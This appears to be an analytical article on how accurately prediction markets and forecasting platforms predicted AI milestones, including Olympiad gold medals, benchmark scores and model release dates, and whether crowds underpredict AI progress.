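o3 also did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 75.7% within its usual spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The puzzles no longer separate the best models. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

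*When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) is a Metaculus question about another contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics, where school students solve programming problems. The crowd's final median was 28 November 2025, but the question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. An earlier forecast had a median of 25 February 2026 and a lower quartile of 26 March 2025, so at that point the crowd gave less than a 25% chance to a date as early as the actual one.

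These tests cover different skills, but the new training method behind reasoning models improved scores on all of them. A forecaster who assumed in November 2024 that progress would continue at its old pace would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and puzzles for the same reason. Counting these as separate errors would overstate how often the forecaster misjudged AI.

### Forecasting Olympiad gold

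At the IMO, high school students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They write full proofs, which graders mark out of 42 points overall. A gold medal required 35 points in 2025, equal to five perfect solutions.

The largest Manifold market on the subject grew out of a February 2022 disagreement between AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests held through 2025, having been built before that contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They agreed that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if it happened. This matches the log score, which improves by one bit when a forecaster doubles the probability assigned to the actual outcome. On Metaculus' baseline scale, 8% would score −264 if an AI won gold, and 16% would score −164.

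About 2,900 traders took part in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2024, the price apparently rose by 20 points after an article, soon withdrawn, reported that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level. It rose by another 30 when Google DeepMind confirmed the result. The price was 69% around the time of the news, a year before an AI reached gold.

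OpenAI's o3 pushed the price higher still. One trader commented on Manifold that "the jump to 85%" was a big change in mood from a year earlier. Another asked why o3 had moved the price so much, when the earlier rise had been due to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised theorem-proving system, and there had been no news about it since July. A third replied that o3 offered a second route to gold, because OpenAI's next reasoning model might succeed even if Google never improved AlphaProof.

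The price of 85% may also have included the chance that the market would resolve Yes in an easier way, through o3 achieving a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems, which were already public. Traders disagreed over whether this should count. One argued that it should if o3 hadn't seen the problems in training, while another, who had bet 10,000 mana on No, thought that only a system built before the contest qualified. Christiano settled the matter by saying he would judge only the 2025 contest.

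The price later fell to 45%. Commenters remembered it at about 50% a week before the result and between 26% and 40% just before.

A second market followed a similar path. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* covered only the 2025 contest. It allowed the AI to write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but gave it the same time as the students and no internet access. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. The table shows the price as more people traded, with the Brier score each price would earn if the answer was Yes:

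| Market and number of traders | Price | Brier score if Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 52 traders | 77% | 0.05 |
| Manifold, 142 traders | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold, 206 traders | 51% | 0.24 |
| Manifold, 294 traders | 44% | 0.31 |
| Manifold, 318 traders | 38% | 0.38 |
| Manifold, 329 traders | 43% | 0.32 |

The 38% price dates from mid-June 2025 or later, at most about a month before the contest. Crowds usually look more accurate when scored close to the event, but here the early traders would score much better than the late ones. A single event can't show which price was better calibrated.

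The traders had reasons to become more doubtful. That spring, leading language models scored less than 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that helps select the American IMO team. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro soon scored about 25%, but one trader noted that testers had run it after the problems were public. Another pointed out that FrontierMath requires only a correct final answer, while the IMO requires a complete proof. Developers had trained reasoning models mostly on problems with short answers, so the models' success on FrontierMath didn't necessarily mean they could write proofs.

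One trader bought No shares after an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, thinking Tao might have inside information that AI couldn't finish in time. Others seem to have sold because no company had said it would try. But nobody could have produced a result on the 2025 problems before the contest, so the companies' silence was weak evidence.

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google on 21 July. Both systems solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google had previously scored 28 with a more specialised system that took longer than the students were allowed. This time, both companies used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

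Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the result relied on recently developed techniques and had surprised even many researchers at the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). If so, even a well-connected trader might not have known that gold was likely. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led the OpenAI project, forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025 at his PhD advisor's request. He predicted a score of only 30% on MATH, a much easier benchmark, and thought that everyone else was too optimistic.

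### Was the gold medal a surprise about AI?

The price of 43% may have reflected uncertainty about how hard the problems would be as well as about AI's ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. More than 15% of the students solved the third problem, the highest share for a third problem in a decade. The same systems might have missed gold if that problem had been harder.

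thebayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, thought that Google's 2024 system might have won gold on the 2025 problems. On this view, the medal itself wasn't very surprising, but it was surprising that general language models could win it. A market that counts any AI system can't distinguish between the two. Its traders could have been right about Google's specialised systems and still not have expected language models to improve so quickly at proofs.

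*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) takes the result as a clearer failure of forecasting. It quotes a list of median predicted dates for Olympiad gold, to which the table adds the actual wait until July 2025:

| Date of forecast | Median predicted year | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
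| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

In all four forecasts, the predicted wait was at least twice as long as the actual one. The largest correction came between 2021 and 2022, when the median moved 14 years closer. Because the forecasts are about the same event, they are much weaker evidence of a general bias than four misses on unrelated questions would be.

The list doesn't name a platform or give the resolution criteria. It may come from Metaculus' long-running question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened four months before the first date on the list. The question's median was July 2026 with 281 forecasters and 15 August 2026 with 296. If the list does come from this question, the July 2025 results didn't settle it, because neither company had released its system as open source.

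### One result, different answers

The resolution rules of Polymarket's market on Olympiad gold explain why its forecast looks terrible from the title alone. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows 929 traders and $1 million in trading, with the last Yes shares selling for 0.1 cents. The market would resolve Yes if either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad prize showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the contest, which ruled out OpenAI's and Google's systems.

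The market's price of 0.1% mainly reflected traders' knowledge of its rules. That price would get a Brier score of 0.000001 if the market resolved No under those rules, but 0.998, almost the worst possible, if an analyst recorded the answer as Yes because two companies had announced gold-medal scores.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge, together with the trading firm XTX Markets. Its trading volume was about $88,000. While Manifold was near 70%, a trader there noticed that real-money markets were near 30%, and another guessed that those markets were probably about an open-source AI. Comparing the prices alone would have greatly overstated how much the platforms disagreed about AI.

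A stricter question about Olympiad gold, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), was whether the public could have used an existing model to win gold once the problems were online. It resolved No on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31% and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 11.9%, while gold required 83%.

The few forecasts on this narrower subject were good. Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* was at 12%, although only nine people had traded on it. In 2022, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved that problem, which was the sixth.

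Fifteen Metaculus users had also answered *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* Their median forecast was 21 November 2025, with quartiles of 21 June 2025 and 25 August 2026. These dates included an expected wait for public access, which a forecast about any AI system, public or not, doesn't have to include.

### Whose score counts

Companies usually announce a new model's scores before anyone else can test it, so people who resolve questions must decide whether to accept those scores. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs and required them to agree on every score. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs. Christiano had said in advance that he would accept a company's grading if it looked defensible, so OpenAI didn't need official confirmation to meet his terms.

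FrontierMath was more contentious. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI then reported a score of 32% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, using programming tools and extra computing power. One trader in the Manifold market said this was more than twice the score in Epoch AI's own test, and thought the 32% was meaningless because companies had such a strong incentive to inflate their results.

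Another trader was 95% sure the score was real and thought it should count. The trader believed OpenAI had measured a model together with its tools, while Epoch AI had tested the model in a simpler setup. If so, both scores could be genuine. Manifold had already used OpenAI's figure to resolve the earlier FrontierMath market, so anyone who correctly predicted Epoch AI's result could still have lost.

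The number of attempts can matter just as much. A trader cited an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that existing models, with many attempts between them, might solve at most about 70% of FrontierMath. Together they had solved 57% across all recorded runs, and no single model could do that in one try. The market didn't allow a system to submit many answers and keep the one an automatic grader marked correct.

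*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a comparison by Tao that explains why such details matter. If a team leader gave the students several days per problem, let them work together, and submitted only their best solution, a team that might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reach gold. If the leader could also quietly withdraw the team when it failed, the public would see only the successes. Tao therefore declined to comment on companies' self-reported results unless they had disclosed their methods before the contest.

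Christiano's rules for the bet dealt with some of these problems. An AI could generate many candidate proofs and choose among them itself, but a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. The rules still depended on companies' honesty, since Christiano planned to give them the benefit of the doubt if they reported an attempt within a week.

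The questions also differed on cost. Manifold's market on the 2025 IMO set no limit on computing power within the time allowed, while its FrontierMath market capped the cost at a human's wages for the same work. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes an 80%-confidence estimate that the computing for an Olympiad run cost more than $1 million. If that is right, the run could count as a gold medal in the IMO market but would have been far too expensive to count under the FrontierMath market's cap.

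## Release dates and company events

The public can see whether a model is available, so a release date seems easier to settle than a benchmark score. But companies often give a few customers access before everyone else, so traders have to predict what will count as a release. They also have to predict whether the company will postpone or cancel the model.

### Turning a row of deadlines into one forecast

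Prediction markets often split a release question into several deadlines. On 12 July 2025, 26 days before OpenAI released GPT-5, traders on Manifold gave it a 24% chance of coming out before August, 75% before September and 92% before 2026. Each deadline had its own yes-or-no contract, but the same release date would settle all of them.

Subtracting each price from the next gives a probability distribution over release dates. For example, the chance of a release in August was 75% − 24% = 51%. The remaining 8% covers all later dates and the chance that the model is never released. The last two columns of the table show a simple forecast for comparison, explained below.

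| Deadline | Days away | Manifold price | Chance of release since previous deadline | Rival forecast: by deadline | Rival forecast: since previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | 20 | 24% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| Before September | 51 | 75% | 51% | 53% | 27% |
| Before October | 81 | 85% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Before November | 112 | 87% | 2% | 81% | 11% |
| Before December | 142 | 89% | 2% | 87% | 7% |
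| Before 2026 | 173 | 92% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| Later or never | – | – | 8% | – | 8% |

GPT-5 came out in August, so the log score for the whole row is ln(0.51), or −0.67. Averaging the squared errors at the six deadlines instead gives 0.030. This average is a rough version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), but it depends on which deadlines the market lists. Six more deadlines in 2026, all priced at 97%, would have roughly halved it without making the forecast any better.

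Subtracting the price of an earlier-deadline contract from that of a later one gives the implied chance of a release between the two dates, but this fails when the later contract is cheaper. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, found Kalshi sellers asking 94 cents for a GPT-6 release before November and 93 cents for one before 2027, which implies a −1% chance of a release in the last two months of the year. Hari attributed this to thin trading in the later contract.

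### A constant chance per day

The simplest forecast to compare with the traders' assumes that a model which hasn't come out yet is equally likely to do so on any day:

P(by T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here T is the number of days until the deadline, and λ is the *hazard rate*, roughly the chance of a release on each day.

One way to choose λ is from past releases. Hari dates GPT-2 to February 2019, GPT-3 to June 2020 and GPT-4 to March 2023. Two new numbered models in the 77 months from GPT-2's release to July 2025 give a λ of about 0.00085 per day. Another way is to use the traders' last price. A 92% chance within 173 days requires λ = −ln(0.08) ÷ 173 = 0.0146 per day, which produces the rival forecast in the table.

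| Forecast on 12 July 2025 | Chance given to August | Log score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's traders | 51% | −0.67 | 0.030 |
| Constant hazard, from their last price | 27% | −1.30 | 0.074 |
| Constant hazard, from past releases | 3% | −3.66 | 0.69 |

The historical forecast was easy to beat, since everyone knew that OpenAI was preparing GPT-5. The other forecast is a better test because it starts from the traders' own confidence in a release by the end of the year. Traders beat it because they considered August the most likely month. Their prices implied that, if GPT-5 was not already out, the chance of a release on any given day was 1.4% for the rest of July, 3.6% in August and 1.7% in September.

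A release rate estimated from past releases also depends on which releases we count. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, so the rate for all its major models would be far higher than the rate for whole-number versions alone, such as GPT-5.

Companies don't choose release days at random. In Manifold's *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?*, traders at one point gave 3% to 4% to each day from Tuesday to Thursday in the first week of November 2025, and only 0.1% to each weekend day. If an unreleased model had the same chance of release every day, the probabilities for all these days would be nearly equal.

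Still, the formula helps interpret a price that drifts down. With the hazard of 0.0146, the 92% chance of a GPT-5 release before 2026 would fall to 36% by 1 December if the model still hadn't come out, even without bad news.

### Early or late?

We can estimate a median release date from each row by assuming that the probability is spread evenly between two deadlines. The table includes these estimates for three forecasts of GPT-5 and one of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI first disclosed as Astra on 1 August 2026.

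| Model | Date of forecast | Median release date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 September 2024 | 11 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 6 months too early |
| GPT-5 | 11 April 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 weeks too early |
| GPT-5 | 12 July 2025 | 16 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 9 days too late |
| Astra | 14 August 2026 | 19 September 2026 | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | About 2 weeks too late |

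In September 2024, Manifold's traders gave GPT-5 a 62% chance of coming out before March 2025. The market's description said that people expected the model that year or early the next, and traders seem to have believed it. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* considered May the most likely month, at 29%, and gave August only 10%. In Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), traders put 40% on a release by 15 September and 78% on one by the end of the month.

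The two longer-range forecasts were too early, and the two shorter-range ones were slightly too late. Both longer-range forecasts were about GPT-5, so a single delay could explain both errors. That delay is weak evidence about the pace of AI research, because OpenAI introduced o1 and o3 in the meantime. In the September 2024 market, one trader asked whether o1-preview, an early version of o1, would count as GPT-5.

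The average squared error for that row does not show that the September forecast was six months off. All six deadlines resolved No, and the error of 0.108 looks respectable partly because the first four were easy. The last deadline was in March 2025, so traders would have got the same score if GPT-5 had come out in 2030.

Repeating a question every month also makes forecasters look more skilled than they are. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* lists 13 sister markets with monthly deadlines from February 2024 to February 2025, and all 13 resolved No. Someone who said 10% every time would have a Brier score of 0.01 on them without knowing when GPT-5 was coming. The January 2026 market was at 91% in April 2025, and it resolved Yes.

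Metaculus' second GPT-5 question, by lbiii, opened in March 2024, and the crowd's forecast was also vague for most of the question's lifetime. The Community Prediction earned a baseline score of 11.6. Its score would be about 15 without the 147 days after the release that counted as zero.

### The last week

Prices became much more precise in the week of GPT-5's release. According to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, Polymarket prices implied a 75% chance of a release by Sunday 10 August. If we spread Manifold's July forecast for August evenly over the month, a model still unreleased on Monday 4 August had only about a 16% chance of release by that Sunday. The rest of the increase came from later news, which included press leaks and comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a podcast and on X. Some people also suspected that insiders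 were behind large purchases from new accounts.

Odds jumped for other releases too. According to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026), the market's odds of a GPT-5.5 announcement by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The contract for 30 April had already been at 89%, and OpenAI released the model that month. Before the leak, traders expected GPT-5.5 by the end of April, but were much less sure it would come by the 23rd.

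Traders bet heavily on exact release dates. Accrue shows $13.5 million of trading in Polymarket's 18 contracts on the release date of Google's Gemini 3. The winning contract, for 18 November 2025, accounts for $9.3 million of that. Any purchases made after Google's announcement would add to the winning contract's volume without showing foresight.

Some of the best-timed bets may come from people who already know the answer. Drew reported that in the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet on a release by 13 December, and four of them made over $13,000 in total. The profits alone don't prove that the traders were insiders. But if they were, a good score in the final week partly measures how quickly inside information reaches the market.

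### The day before GPT-6

On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, traders were almost certain that a release was close but didn't know what OpenAI would call it. Kalshi had two rows of deadlines. One counted the release of Astra under any name, while the other required a model called GPT-6 or higher. By mid-afternoon, Astra's release before October was at about 98.5% and GPT-6's was at about 88%. Assuming that OpenAI had no other GPT-6 on the way, dividing the second price by the first gives the chance that Astra would carry the new number:

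0.88 ÷ 0.985 = 89%

The same GPT-6 contract rose from about 19% at 11 a.m. to above 80% by 12:30. Hari found no OpenAI statement that day to explain the rise. OpenAI's last five posts had used only the name Astra, and the press had reported in July that the company hadn't decided on a number.

Hari also asked six AI models to estimate the chance of the GPT-6 name from the public record, without showing them any prices. Their median estimate was 39%. He argued that a price that moves 60 points without news is evidence about other traders rather than about the world. A day later OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Astra. On the name alone, the Brier scores were 0.01 for the afternoon price, 0.37 for the AI panel, and 0.64 for the 11 a.m. prices, which implied a chance of about 20%.

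The afternoon traders may have seen leaked information, or they may have been lucky. Either way, the market's forecast that day would look excellent or terrible depending on whether an analyst used the morning or afternoon price.

### Altman's removal and return

Leadership changes can happen without a public schedule. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A Manifold market on his position had opened in September. On Manifold's own site, the price was steady until the day of the firing and then collapsed. A chart of the market embedded in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) showed the probability declining gradually from October, as if traders had sensed trouble, but the post's author thought this was a bug in the chart.

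Traders were also slow to predict Sam Altman's return. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) describes how Polymarket's contract on his return rose from 10% to 55% in about 24 hours, as most employees demanded that three directors resign and investors pressed for his reinstatement. Along the way, the price fell back to 18% around midday on Monday. Because Altman did return, the Brier scores for these prices are 0.81 at 10%, 0.67 at 18% and 0.20 at 55%, where lower is better. For most of that time, the crowd did worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25.

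The market was small. Traders had bet about $211,000 when CoinDesk described it, and Struct puts the final total at $367,000 from 225 traders.

The Metaculus question *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* ended with a forecast of 99% but a baseline score of only 0.6. The deadline was two years away, so nearly all of the scoring period fell after the question resolved, and that time counted as zero. If a question runs for five days of a possible 770, even a perfect forecast scores only 0.65.

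Altman did not immediately regain his seat on OpenAI's board. In a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would announce his return to the board by 30 November, Yes last traded at 0.1 cents, according to Struct. The outcome was easy to forecast by then, so scoring the final price would give a very good Brier score.

Contracts on valuations usually ask whether a company will reach a threshold at any point before a deadline. In about June 2026, Struct listed SpaceX, which also develops the Grok AI models, at 100% to reach valuations of $1.75 trillion, $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion by the end of the month. Reaching the highest valuation would also settle the other two contracts, so the three amount to one forecast. The outcome was evidently known by then, so these prices don't show how early traders predicted it. Anthropic was at 59% to reach $1.75 trillion by 31 December, a deadline that hasn't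 passed yet.

### Models that companies shelve

A constant hazard has another flaw. If we wait long enough, 1 − exp(−λT) approaches 100%, but some models never come out. We can allow for this by multiplying by c, the chance that the company will ever release the model:

P(by T) = c × (1 − exp(−λT))

With c at 80%, the forecast never rises above 80%, however distant the deadline.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). Bets on a Gemini 3.5 release could still have been right, because Polymarket's *Gemini 3.5 released by...?* counted any publicly available model with that name. On 13 May 2026, its traders gave an 8% chance to a release by the end of May and 24% to one by the end of July. Five days later, Orrery's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* showed the May contract at 83%. At least one of the two May prices was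 far from the outcome, since the 8% would score 0.85 if the contract resolved Yes and the 83% would score 0.69 if it resolved No.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Early that month, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) displayed a 29% chance of a release by the end of October and 74% by the end of the year. People had traded only $1 in total, so these percentages hardly represent a crowd forecast. Neither deadline has passed, and the release of an Astra model with a higher version number would still count.

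### What counts as a release

Some traders learn what counts as a release only after they have bet. In a Manifold market on whether GPT-5 would launch by the end of July 2025, a trader asked what would happen if OpenAI announced the model in July but hadn't begun to roll it out. The market's creator replied that the public had to be able to use the model.

Polymarket's usual rules count an open beta or a waitlist that anyone can join as a release, but not a closed beta. Kalshi's rules for GPT-6 count a model that is available only through an expensive subscription. In Manifold's market on Gemini 3, access for "some members of the general public" was enough. The creator of that market would annul the question if the release fell on different dates in New York and California.

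On 3 September, OpenAI said Astra was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations" and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the coming days (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The day before, Polymarket traders had put the chance of a release by 3 September at 85.5%. If that contract had the same rules as Polymarket's other Astra deadline contracts, the limited rollout wouldn't have counted as a release, and traders who had picked the right day could still have lost.

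A much larger dispute was over whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform before the end of 2025. Traders bet more than $59 million on the question, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this made it "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote. A forecast of 90% would get a Brier score of 0.01 or 0.81, depending on how voters interpreted "live".

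## Whether crowds underpredict AI progress

Whether crowds underpredict AI progress depends on the type of question. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, and forecasters expected less progress than o3 and the Olympiad gold medals showed. On questions about whether an event will happen by a deadline, crowds have sometimes expected the event too soon. Forecasts of real-world effects, such as company revenue and public concern, have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

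These errors can occur in the same year, for example if a model scores higher on a test than anyone forecast but nobody publishes the paper that another question asked about.

### Events with a deadline

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a study of whether the Metaculus crowd's errors leaned in one direction. He collected 259 AI questions and could use 64 that had resolved. For each one, he took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way from the question's opening to its close, before the answer became obvious.

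Forty-one of these were yes-or-no questions, nearly all about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The crowd's probabilities add up to 17.5, so about 17 or 18 of the developments should have happened if the crowd was unbiased, but only 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening was 2.5%. Dillon repeated the calculation with the lower quartile of forecasts on each question, and the chance rose to 25%, so the more cautious forecasters may have been unbiased. He also warned that AI questions are correlated, so the chance of 11 or fewer was higher than 2.5%.

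The crowd gave these developments an average chance of 43%, and 27% of them happened. Yet its Brier score of 0.203 was almost exactly what it would expect if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. This is possible because a bias towards yes makes low forecasts score better than expected and high forecasts score worse. If a crowd gives 30% to events that happen 15% of the time, it scores 0.15, better than the expected 0.21. If it gives 70% to events that happen half the time, it scores 0.29, worse than the expected 0.21. The two effects probably cancelled out here. Always forecasting the base rate of 27% would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

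All 41 questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they can't show whether crowds expect too much over five or ten years. Some resolved "no" for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. In one case, nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. In another, researchers met the technical requirements but hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

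The date questions are only weak evidence of the opposite bias. Of 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had resolved by 2021, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. Most of the 41 had long horizons, so a question could usually resolve by then only if the event came early, which would make even a perfect crowd look too slow.

Dillon therefore checked all 41 questions, including those still open, and worked out how likely the crowd had thought each one was to resolve by then. The third column of the table shows how many resolutions those probabilities imply:

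| Crowd's chance of resolution by mid-2021 | Questions | Implied resolutions | Actual resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |

Of the 11 questions in the first three rows, the crowd expected about 6 to 8 to resolve, and 4 did. This is weak evidence that the crowd expected events too soon, but one of the open questions in the top row arguably should have resolved already. Across all 41 questions, the crowd's forecasts imply about 6 to 16 resolutions, a range that includes the actual total of 7.

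The remaining 16 questions asked for a number. Eight resolved in the direction of faster or less safe progress than the crowd's median and eight in the direction of slower or safer progress, so there was no sign of bias. But there was a clear sign of overconfidence, because about half the answers should have landed between the crowd's quartiles and only two did. If the questions were independent and the crowd well calibrated, the chance of two or fewer landing there would be about 0.2%. Both of those questions were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. On another question, bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips and pushed the answer far outside what forecasters expected.

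Dillon considered all this to be weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Later cases don't settle whether crowds underpredict AI progress. The long-range forecast dates for GPT-5 were too early and Manifold's early prices may have been too high, but AI won Olympiad gold sooner than forecasters expected.

### The Hypermind contest

The best-known evidence of underprediction comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, organised in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and asked for the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

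| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

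The scores on MATH and MMLU were above the crowd's 90% intervals. On MATH, the best system had scored only 6.9% when the contest began, and Steinhardt had thought the crowd's forecast of 52% for June 2025 was surprisingly high. AI almost reached that score three years early. Progress was slower than expected only on the adversarial image test, which worried Steinhardt because that test measures robustness, a safety property.

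The crowd forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. That score came from Minerva, whose developers released the result on the day the forecast fell due. Until then the best score was about 7%, as Steinhardt noted in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), so if the result had come out a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been too high. The crowd's original forecast for 2023 would still have been too low, at 21% against an actual score of 69.6%.

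The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question when shared among 60 to 70 people. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that a wider forecast might have covered the MMLU result but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports that its author finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

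But better-paid forecasters without these limits also underpredicted progress. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. By June 2022, AI had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

### After the first surprise

The Metaculus crowd did much better the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores by 30 June 2023. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus forecasts were very similar but slightly higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Neither set of forecasts was consistently too high or too low.

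Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the actual score fell far outside their final distribution. They had until mid-August to forecast, so they could have read Steinhardt's forecasts first. But on MATH they were more precise than Metaculus, and the answer fell within their range. One participant suggested that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that displaying current scores may have anchored them to low numbers. This participant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

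Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from a 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, which AI passed a year early. Steinhardt attributed this low forecast to their failure to predict Minerva's result. He took that failure as a sign of poor intuitions, although they may also have run out of time. The experts did better, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva's result before their forecasts were due.

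Steinhardt's ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and a good forecast can also be partly luck. Steinhardt found that he had forgotten one major source of improvement, that newer models would learn from more data. He had also overlooked the possibility of a new model having less specialised mathematics training than the previous leader.

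The original Hypermind forecasts remained too low in later years. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 2025, and that question resolved at 94.8%. Metaculus users' final forecast of 95% was almost exact, but they made it close to the deadline, so it doesn't show that in 2021 they expected such fast progress.

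### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

Four benchmarks, two of them closely related to language models, are a narrow test of AI progress. Prieto's broader analysis, which Open Philanthropy (2023) published, covers the 69 resolved questions from the grant-maker's Metaculus tournament. These include questions about benchmark scores, counts of new research papers, computing power, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

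Prieto looked at where each answer fell in the crowd's forecast at the time the question closed. If the crowd had given a 90% chance to values below the actual one, the answer was at the 90th percentile. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd was unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Too many high percentiles would mean that the crowd underpredicted progress.

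Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But within the categories there were opposite errors:

| Type of question | Crowd's error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The crowd's forecasts on benchmark questions were too low, but errors in other categories hid this bias in the overall result. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, although the evidence was weaker for economic indicators. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked how much of the pattern was a statistical artefact. He suggested considering how likely the crowd would be to forecast too low again on a similar number of new benchmark questions.

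It's also unclear whether all these questions measured AI progress. Some asked about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Several of the leading machines had no graphics chips, the hardware most AI developers use. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions were due to resolve before, or very soon after, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

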